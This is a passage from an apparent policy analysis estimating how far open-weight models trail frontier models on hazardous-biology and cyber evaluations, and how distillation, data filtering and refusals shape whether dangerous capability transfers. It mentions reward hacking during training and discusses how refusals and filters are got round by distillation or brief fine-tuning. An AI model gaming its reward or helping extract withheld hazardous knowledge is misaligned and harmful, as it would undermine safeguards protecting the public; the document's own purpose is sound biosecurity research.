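| Vals AI, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | BioMysteryBench | Count as failures | 5.5 points, or at least 3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | Retried refused tasks | 4 to 7 months |
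| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Closed models' filters off | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | Closed models' filters off | 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | – | About 8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026, in The Decoder | Several | 291 cyber tasks | – | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | – | 6 to 7 months |
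| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | – | 3.4 and 2.2 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Many | 8 private and 9 public benchmarks | – | 8 to 10 months private, 4 to 6 public |

### Why the figures differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro is two months behind the frontier by one estimate and eight by another. The evaluators used somewhat different rules for deciding when two models are equal, which can change the estimated lag by a couple of months. The rest of the difference probably comes mostly from using different tests.

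The measured gap between open-weight and frontier models seems to depend a lot on whether the benchmark questions are public. In CAISI's software tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by less than 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which anyone can download, and by 36 points on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Zhipu AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on CAISI's private benchmark it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

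The usual explanation is that open-weight developers pay more attention to well-known benchmarks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the leading Chinese developers focus on them slightly more than American ones do because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. He also thinks it would be naive to attribute all their progress to this focus, and calls their models "genuinely strong".

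Open-weight models may be further behind on private tests partly because of the kind of work those tests require, though. The private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models* mostly test difficult reasoning and long tasks, while most of the public ones resemble exams. PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified also differ in more than secrecy, since PortBench involves rewriting whole programs in another language and SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing particular faults.

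Private tests can also overstate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open-weight models on a host other than the developer's own service, which may lower the score. The analysis of 17 benchmarks notes this problem, and also that closed developers may have had some exposure to the questions in FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, two of its private benchmarks. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running downloaded weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Zhipu AI's published scores. It still found a very large gap on PortBench, so bad hosting can't be the whole explanation for the lag.

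Lags are also longer on long tasks than on short ones. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2's lag was four months on short tasks and almost seven on the simulated networks. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and it can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The same uncertainty would affect agent tests of hazardous biology.

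Refusals matter less in these cyber results than they do in biology. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. CAISI had versions of the leading closed models without their external filters, though those models still had the refusals they learned in training.

### Which comparison is most useful for biology

Cyber capabilities have been measured the most, but they are a poor guide to biology. Zhipu AI specifically trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A program can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can let a model practise on thousands of examples. There is no equally easy way to check advice about a failing cell culture. Open-weight developers also lack a strong commercial reason to improve their models' ability to work with dangerous pathogens. AISI warns against using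 its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

This suggests that the lag in hazardous biology could be longer than in cyber. But cyber tests also involve long tasks, which are harder for open-weight models, while most hazardous biology tests consist of written questions. In CAISI's assessment, the gaps on science questions were small. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, those questions are public, unlike most of the hazardous biology tests that Zhang and colleagues used.

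Open-weight models may lag further behind frontier models on tests with images than on text-only tests. Epoch AI found them about seven months behind on a furniture-assembly test that uses photographs. That test doesn't involve biology, but the same weakness would lower a model's score on VCT's image questions.

CAISI's estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 is probably the best single guide to how far open-weight models trail closed ones on written questions about hazardous biology. The estimate covers several subjects, uses both public and private tests, and comes from an evaluator with unfiltered versions of the main closed models and its own copy of the open weights. LatchBio's comparison of K3 with Opus 4.6 gives nearly the same lag on ordinary biology. The gpt-oss result is closer to hazardous biology, but it is 16 months old, and OpenAI had trained that model specially for biology.

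Six months is therefore a reasonable working estimate, though the better measurements are consistent with anything from four to ten months. An evaluator could narrow that range by testing GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed models released since late 2025 on HPCT, MBCT and the text-only part of VCT, with refusals removed from every model.

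## How distillation passes capability from one model to another

A developer whose model is six months behind can repeat the research that put the leader ahead, or it can use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes companies using distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The methods are the same whether or not the teacher's developer has agreed, but outsiders usually get less information from the teacher.

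Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some distillation methods need the probability that the teacher model assigns to each token, while others need only the text it writes.

| Method | What the teacher supplies | Possible if the service returns only text? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every possible next token | No |
| Training on answers | Finished answers | Yes |
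| Training on reasoning traces | The working that leads to each answer | Only if the service shows the working |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for text that the student wrote | No |
| Grading | A score, or a choice between two answers | Yes |

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model calculates a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. It then picks one token, so the finished text doesn't show how likely the others were.

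Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed that a student can learn a lot from the probabilities of answers the teacher did not choose. Their example is an image of a BMW. A good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between the two reflects what the classifier has learned about how things look. Such small numbers have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues divide each logit z by a temperature T before converting it:

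qᵢ = e^(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ ÷ T)

Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 2. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 5, they are 64%, 23% and 13%, which makes the difference between the two wrong answers easy for the student to learn.

The student trains at the same temperature to bring its own probabilities, q, close to the teacher's, p:

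loss = −T² × Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ), a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature, which weakens the training signal by roughly that factor. This correction matters when the developer adds a second loss for getting the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues found that adding this second loss helped when it had a low weight. For a language model, the developer sums the loss over all the tokens in the training text.

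The original experiments used networks that recognised handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test. A smaller one made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned from the probabilities the large network assigned to each digit. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against that answer. It had presumably learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

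This method can't be used through a service that returns only text, because the student's developer never sees p. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) write in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that commercial services hide their next-token probabilities, training data and architecture. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can see its probabilities. The method also usually requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, but *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) proposes a way to remove this restriction.

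### Training on the teacher's answers

A developer who has only the teacher's text can train the student to predict it, token by token:

loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token the teacher wrote at step t. With unlimited samples from the teacher, this method would push the student towards the same probabilities as the first. But each sample gives only one token per step, so the student needs much more data to learn the same thing.

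Gudibande and colleagues tested the method when ChatGPT was new. They trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations and answers already online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse.

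The students had learned ChatGPT's style. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning method in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. Raters without expertise in the subject could easily miss such errors, which is a good reason to measure distillation with questions that have definite answers.

Narrow imitation worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the factual test, it scored close to ChatGPT on that test. They concluded that imitating ChatGPT across all subjects would take an enormous and far more varied dataset, and that open developers would gain more by building better base models (models trained only on general text).

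### Training on reasoning traces

That conclusion now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics and programming. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, producing a reasoning trace. Training on these traces gives the student examples of how the teacher breaks a problem into steps, checks them and goes back after a mistake.

The best-known demonstration is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. It then trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 examples that R1 had generated, without using reinforcement learning on them.

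DeepSeek also ran a useful comparison. It took a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's outputs. The two versions show how much of the distance to the teacher distillation covered:

share of the gap recovered = (distilled student − comparison student) ÷ (teacher − comparison student)

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the distilled student scored 72.6%, the comparison student 47.0% and R1 79.8%. The distilled student therefore beat the comparison student by 25.6 points, which is 78% of R1's 32.8-point lead over the comparison student.

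| Test | Comparison student | Distilled student | Teacher | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The often-quoted AIME result is the highest of the four, but it is imprecise because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the share of the gap recovered by about 10 percentage points. The MATH-500 share is also unreliable, because the test is nearly saturated and the whole gap is less than six points. GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, physics and chemistry, is the closest of these tests to dangerous biology, and distillation recovered less than half of the gap on it.

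The share also depends on the comparison student. Replacing DeepSeek's comparison student with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, gives nearly the same shares, 76% on AIME and 45% on GPQA Diamond. A base model with no reasoning training would probably have scored lower and made distillation look more effective, while a more successful reinforcement learning run would have made it look less effective. The formula's accuracy therefore depends on the guess about what the student's developer would have done without the teacher.

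Besides using reasoning traces, DeepSeek started from much better base models than Gudibande and colleagues had in 2023 and used roughly nine times as many examples. Its comparison student controls for the base model, but DeepSeek did not train a student on R1's final answers without the traces. The experiment therefore shows that distillation from a reasoning model works well, but not how much of the gain came from the traces.

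Closed models rarely offer a student the same material, because their developers usually hide the full traces, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

### On-policy distillation

A student model trained on the teacher's text is trained only to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. After an early mistake, it may have to continue a kind of text that never came up in training. Training on more of the teacher's text doesn't fully fix this.

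In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it token by token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, give the usual reward for each token:

reward = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 25% and the teacher gives it 50%, the reward is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 1%, the reward is −3.2. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a single pass or fail at the end doesn't identify which step was wrong.

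Maximising the average reward minimises the KL divergence in the reverse direction, Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ). The original version penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, whereas the reverse version penalises it for writing things the teacher would rarely write. A small student can therefore concentrate on the approaches it can manage and ignore the teacher's other approaches.

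The teacher still has to supply probabilities. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the common practice of requesting them only for the tokens that the student ranks as most likely at each step, but a service that returns only text can't supply even those. Developers can use the method between their own models, and *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* reports that the developer of KAT-Coder-V2 used it to combine five specialised coding models into one. Developers can also use someone else's open-weight model as the teacher, so once one strong open-weight model exists, on-policy distillation can help other open-weight models learn from it.

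### Using the teacher as a grader

A teacher can also judge answers during reinforcement learning. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them or picks the better of two, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This works through a text-only service, but a single score carries far less information than a full solution. The student also has to produce some good answers by itself before the teacher can reward them.

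DeepSeek used a version of this method for general questions. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order so that position wouldn't bias the result. It kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference and trained a separate reward model to reproduce the judgements.

For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek used fixed rules, such as checking the final answer, instead of model graders. It had found that a student in long training tends to discover answers that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. Even for general questions, it used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. In DeepSeek's experience, a model grader is reliable mainly when it has a reference answer and the answer is short. A grader is easiest to fool on long practical advice, which is also where it would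 be most useful, because a program can't check the answer.

### What the student can absorb

The students in *DeepSeek-R1* differ widely in size, and the results show that some abilities transfer to small models much better than others. The table also includes GPT-4o, a closed model from May 2024 that did not write long reasoning traces.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
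| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 16.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 37.6% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 53.1% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 32.9% | 49.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics, but on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 70-billion-parameter student was slightly worse than the 32-billion one at mathematics but better at science. A plausible explanation is that a small model can learn a method of reasoning but can store few facts, although the base models also differed in their earlier training.

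The leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so size should limit them much less than it limits small students. Evidence from small students may therefore understate how much factual knowledge a large student could learn from the same teacher.

The training prompts also matter. Gudibande and colleagues' student models improved on factual questions only when their training data contained similar questions. Hinton's student could recognise a digit missing from its training data because it was trained on the probabilities the teacher gave that digit for images of other digits. A student trained only on text doesn't get those probabilities, so on a subject the teacher's answers don't cover, it has to rely on what it learned before and whatever carries over from other subjects.

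A student model can improve by training on its teacher's traces even when they reach wrong answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) trained some Qwen3 base models on traces that answered science questions correctly and others on traces that answered them incorrectly. Both groups improved by similar amounts, and both improved at mathematics, which was not in the training data. The students seem to have learned how to work through a problem more than they learned the answers.

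This makes teacher errors less of an obstacle to learning to reason. It also suggests that a student can improve a lot from traces while gaining very little new knowledge, since wrong answers would otherwise have done more harm. When the student is learning facts, it probably matters whether the teacher's mistakes vary. If they do, and the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student that sees many samples can learn the right answer because it appears most often. If the teacher always makes the same mistake, the samples give the student no way to correct it.

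### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how results depend on the student, the teacher and the amount of data. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using the first method, with the teacher's full probabilities. Their measure is the model's loss in predicting new text, so lower is better. In simplified form, their law is:

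student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher's performance rises above what the student could reach by ordinary training.

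A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises g. For a student of fixed size with a fixed amount of data, improving the teacher helps up to a point and then makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. The law predicted losses to within about 1%, and the teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's own loss.

Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training, which always caught up given enough data or computing power. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training budget stayed below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer following the frontier meets the second condition, because somebody else has paid for the teacher. On this evidence, distillation mostly saves a follower time and money rather than raising the level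 it could eventually reach alone.

These laws may not hold for training on reasoning traces or for on-policy distillation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the laws describe learning from a fixed body of text, while in on-policy distillation the text changes as the student learns.

Still, experiments with on-policy distillation found the same general problem. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers of broadly similar ability for one small Qwen student. The better teacher had slightly lower test scores, but its choice of tokens already overlapped more with the student's. A teacher's feedback is less informative if the student's reasoning is unlike the teacher's own from the first line.

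Developers can partly work around a mismatch between the two models. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), the student wrote all its answers once, before training began, and the same answers were used throughout. For pairs with little initial overlap, this worked better than collecting new answers as the student changed. Mismatch seems to hinder distillation, but how much depends on the method as well as on the two models.

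### Students that surpass their teachers

In some circumstances a student can do better than its teacher. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They then used each one as a teacher for students of all five sizes. Every student that was larger than its teacher ended up with a higher score than the teacher. Their fitted law for the student's error rate is:

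student's error = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (teacher's error)^0.95

N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, and a teacher larger than its student counts as the same size. If a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters scores 60%, an error of 0.40, the law predicts an error of about 0.21 for a student with 14 billion parameters, or a score of about 79%. The larger student already has knowledge and reasoning skills that its teacher lacks, and distillation passes on what the teacher gained from reinforcement learning.

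Teachers larger than the student gave little or no benefit. The smallest student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. When teacher and student were the same size, the student scored within half a percentage point of direct reinforcement learning.

The study covers only one family of models and one subject, with a single run for each pair. It uses the student's best score at any point in training, which slightly overstates the student's performance. It also relies on the teacher's token probabilities. An open-weight developer with a large base model could perhaps surpass a closed teacher in a narrow skill, but learning from a closed service's text is different from learning from token probabilities, and harder.

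*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reported less encouraging results from comparing small students' success in one attempt and in many. Distillation made them succeed more often on the first attempt, mainly on problems they could already solve occasionally. The share of problems they could solve in at least one of many attempts rose by about 10 percentage points or less in most set-ups, and by up to 13 points for students that had first trained on the teacher's own answers. A higher score after distillation can therefore mean that the student has become more reliable, with only a modest increase in what it can do.

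In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), the student could not outperform its teacher on the task it trained for. The researchers had made that student by removing parts of the teacher to halve its size, so it had no independent knowledge to add, unlike the larger students in Bao's experiments. Whether a student can outperform its teacher seems to depend largely on the knowledge it had before distillation.

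### Gains in subjects outside the training

Distillation in one subject can improve a model in others. *SimpleOPD* (2026) trained a student called Intern-S2-Preview only on mathematics, and its scores on science tests also rose. Its score on the research questions in FrontierScience went from 1.7 to 5.0, which is still very low. The student also beat its teacher on a physics test, which *SimpleOPD* attributes partly to strengths the student already had.

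This result and the mathematics gains of students trained on science traces are fairly good evidence that reasoning skills carry over between technical subjects. The evidence that knowledge carries over is weaker. The half-size student in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* regained some of its general knowledge when its training for a single task included reasoning traces. But it had lost that knowledge when the researchers cut the model down, so the traces may have restored access to facts that were still partly there. That kind of recovery would not be possible in a student that had never learned the facts.

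## Whether distillation carries hazardous biology

Training a student model to reason better can't give it facts about virology that it never learned. Whether distillation spreads hazardous biology therefore depends on what information open-weight models already contain and what a closed teacher model will still output. No public experiment appears to have measured this directly. The closest evidence comes from models whose developers kept biology out of the training data, and from distillation in chemistry, medicine and mathematics.

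### What a student would have to learn

Biology tests tend to lump together three abilities: recalling facts, reasoning about experiments and troubleshooting practical work. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, for example, lists WMDP, VCT, MBCT and HPCT under one heading, knowledge, which covers formal and tacit knowledge. Distillation probably affects the three very differently.

Most of the facts about hazardous biology are in published papers and textbooks, which open-weight developers can train on as easily as anyone else. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, including scientific documents. It filtered out personal data and sexual content but left filters for particular harms to later models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A teacher model adds little on facts that the student model has already read many times, so distillation would mainly help with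 rare facts.

Distillation may be a poor way to learn rare facts, though. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into a one-billion-parameter student, using the larger models' full probabilities. When the student started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall compared with ordinary training on the same text. When the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved its reasoning, but its factual recall was worse than with ordinary training at every setting.

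By that stage, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most confident about, but only 5% of those the teacher was least confident about. For the least certain facts, distillation gave a training signal about half as strong as the original text did.

An open-weight developer usually starts from a model already trained on trillions of tokens, so the later case fits better. The deficit in recall shrank after further training, and distillation from text alone may have different effects. Still, a paper that contains a fact seems at least as good a source for it as a teacher model that recalls it only partly.

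Reasoning about experiments includes working out which control would distinguish between two explanations of a failed result. It has much in common with other scientific reasoning, which student models readily learn from a teacher model's reasoning traces. A student could therefore improve at it from traces that contain nothing about pathogens.

It is harder to tell whether distillation passes on practical troubleshooting knowledge. Little of it is in the literature, so a teacher model trained mainly on text would have little to pass on to the student. Closed developers may have paid laboratory scientists to write training examples, in which case their models' answers would contain know-how that isn't available elsewhere. Outsiders can't check this, because developers rarely describe their training data in enough detail.

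### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is direct transfer, in which the teacher answers hazardous questions and the student learns the answers. Refusals limit this but don't prevent it, since some closed models refuse far less than others. Some services also substitute a weaker teacher, as Fable 5.2 does with Opus 5. If direct transfer matters, a student should gain much more on subjects its teacher answered than on equally difficult subjects the teacher refused.

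Hazardous capability could also transfer through ordinary biology. Legitimate and hazardous work use many of the same techniques, so answers about routine cell culture could help with both. Written sources also blur the line between them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. It would support this hypothesis if a student that learned only routine biology from its teacher then did better on hazardous biology than a student that learned an equal amount of mathematics.

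Alternatively, the student model may already have the relevant knowledge and learn from the teacher only how to reason with it. If so, training on the teacher's mathematics and programming outputs should improve the student's performance in hazardous biology nearly as much as training on the teacher's biology outputs. The improvement should mostly disappear if the student's earlier training data lacked the relevant papers, and return if the prompt supplies the missing facts.

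Finally, distillation may not contribute materially. Extra training of any kind can raise a score, and *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that random controls often matched or exceeded the gains credited to distillation. If so, a student should improve just as much from an equal amount of training without the teacher.

Beam is the closest thing to a real example. Before reinforcement learning, Reflection used outputs from an earlier Beam, rather than from a stronger outside model, to train the version of Beam that specialised in reasoning and long tasks. Beam still came first on HPCT, where four other open-weight models were within a point of it, and tied for third on the text-only part of VCT-v2. On World Class Bio, which requires rarer knowledge, it came eighth of 13 with 37.9%, ten points behind Kimi K3.

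These scores suggest that a developer can match the best open-weight models on pathogen questions without copying a closed model's answers. They don't show that it can do so without any distillation, because other open-weight models had cleaned, rewritten and checked part of Beam's earlier training data, and the developers of those models may have distilled closed ones. The models compared also differ in size and many other ways, so the deficit on World Class Bio isn't a measure of how much a better teacher would have helped.

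### When the student has never seen the subject

A student model would most need a teacher for a subject that developers had left out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) left out text on dual-use biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed the between 8% and 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. On a version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss in unrelated subjects.

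O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this, more than ten times as much as models in which the researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either.

A few thousand hazardous answers from a teacher would therefore probably not be enough for a student that lacks the background. If each answer, including its working, is 2,000 tokens long, 300 million tokens is 150,000 answers. Getting that many from a teacher that refused 95% of such requests would take three million attempts.

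However, models may learn more efficiently from a teacher model's text than from scientific papers. Reflection rewrote papers as worked problems and tutorials because it believed that models don't learn reasoning best from papers in their original form. Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on about 6,000 answers, and it came close to ChatGPT on factual questions, although it had presumably already been trained on many of those facts.

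O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as large in absolute terms. They expect that getting good training text would be harder, and mention that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A teacher that answered freely would remove much of that obstacle. Refusals by closed models and data filtering by open-weight developers therefore reinforce each other, and a teacher's refusals matter much less if the student was already trained on the literature.

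The filtered models could still use information they were given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the missing subjects, and the models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A student model may need an enormous amount of text to learn a subject in training, but it can immediately apply a single passage in its prompt. If it has a web browser, it can look up facts it never learned, and any reasoning skill it gained through distillation will help it use those facts.

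*Deep Ignorance* is a limited guide to current models. Its models are small and can't follow instructions the way a chatbot does, and its tests are multiple choice. Knowledge of how to troubleshoot an experiment may be easier or harder to restore than the facts in WMDP. Most importantly, few open-weight developers seem to filter their training data this thoroughly, and OpenAI's cuts to gpt-oss's biology data seem to have made little difference.

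How much teacher text a student needs also depends on how its developer kept the subject out of the model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical papers as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. Besides filtering those papers out, they repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting medical text while it was learning everything else. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

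### Knowledge that the teacher withholds

A teacher model that refuses to share hazardous knowledge still has it, and some of it might reach the student in other ways. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report some evidence against this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They suppressed a capability in one model and trained a student with random initial weights to imitate it. The student learned the desired abilities but not the suppressed one.

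But a closed model that refuses virology questions has not had its virology knowledge suppressed in this way, so it can draw on that knowledge when it answers a permitted question about cell biology. Lee and colleagues' student model also started with no knowledge, whereas a real open-weight student may need only a small hint to use what it has already learned.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gives more cause for concern. The researchers trained teachers on benchmark questions, then trained students on text from the teachers that did not include those questions. Every student improved on the science test GPQA, even when the text was only number sequences. The students only weakly picked up, through text, refusals that the researchers had attached to particular trigger phrases.

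The teachers had trained on GPQA itself, so their students may have learned more about answering its questions than about science. The result therefore doesn't establish that a closed model's knowledge of virology passes to its students through everything it writes. It does show that removing hazardous questions from the training text isn't enough to rule out transfer from the teacher. It also suggests that students could inherit abilities more readily than safeguards, although ordinary refusals may behave differently from ones tied to a trigger phrase.

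### Models of DNA and proteins

Filtering has worked less well for biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Researchers from Princeton, Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions tested how well this filtering worked in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025).

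Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in their summary of that work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, that 50 steps of further training restored the model's ability to predict the excluded kind of sequence, in less than an hour on one processor. Even without further training, predictions of the effects of viral mutations based on the model's internal activity were about as good as those of an unfiltered protein model.

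Those predictions still had a correlation of only around 0.2 with measured effects, which Wei and colleagues consider far too low for reliable misuse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also points out that no copy of Evo 2 was trained on the full data, so nobody knows how much capability the filter removed. The study therefore trained protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measured what it took to recover the lost capability.

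The contrast between 50 steps and 10,000 is compatible with the findings of *Deep Ignorance*. A model can infer a lot about one virus from related viruses, because they share ancestry and much of their sequence, but it often can't infer a fact about laboratory practice from related facts in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge in language models because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents.

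Distillation from a chatbot is also different from training a biological model such as Evo 2. Evo 2 trains on genomes, not on written answers like Claude's, and it can't explain why a cell culture died. A language model can operate a biological model as a tool, and a student model could learn that skill from a teacher, but most of the skill is programming and planning.

### Evidence from other subjects

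*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning open-weight models on safeguarded models' outputs closed about 40% of the gap between them and an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry. This is the strongest evidence that a model's refusals don't fully stop hazardous capabilities from passing to models trained on its outputs.

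The result could be different in biology. Chemists can describe much of their work in general written rules, but living material varies and more of the skill in handling it goes unrecorded. The result also depends on the starting gap. On HPCT, for example, GPT-5.5 scored less than four points higher than Beam, so recovering 40% of the gap would add 1.5 points, which is too little to detect with 100 questions. The gap is probably wider in troubleshooting with images and in agent tasks, so researchers would learn more about transfer in biology by testing those.

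Medicine is closer to biology, and results there show that a model can score higher while giving worse advice. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), student models trained on a teacher model's medical reasoning chose the right answer more often, but their written reasoning contained many more factual errors. They had learned to sound like experts on points that the final answer didn't test. Mistral-7B, a weaker base model, improved on both measures, apparently because the teacher supplied competence it lacked.

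A student could improve on VCT in the same way, since the test checks which statements a model selects and not how it explains them. Someone following the model's advice in a laboratory would depend on the explanation. *MedThink* (2026) adds that existing methods for distilling medical reasoning don't establish whether a student's mistakes come from missing knowledge or faulty logic. When a study reports only a total score, readers therefore can't tell whether the teacher improved the student's knowledge or its logic.

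*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tried to separate the effects of reasoning patterns and new knowledge in mathematics. The researchers trained a model on reasoning patterns while avoiding new knowledge, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%. But when both versions could make many attempts at each problem, the original model caught up and eventually overtook the trained one. The paper concludes that distillation extends what a model can do only if it brings new knowledge, and that reasoning patterns alone make the model more accurate.

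That distinction matters less to a novice than to a researcher. An expert can ask a model ten times and recognise the good answer, but the novices in the Active Site trial often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. For them, a model that gives the right answer on the first try is far more useful than one that gives it occasionally. Distillation could therefore make an open-weight model more dangerous without teaching it any biology.

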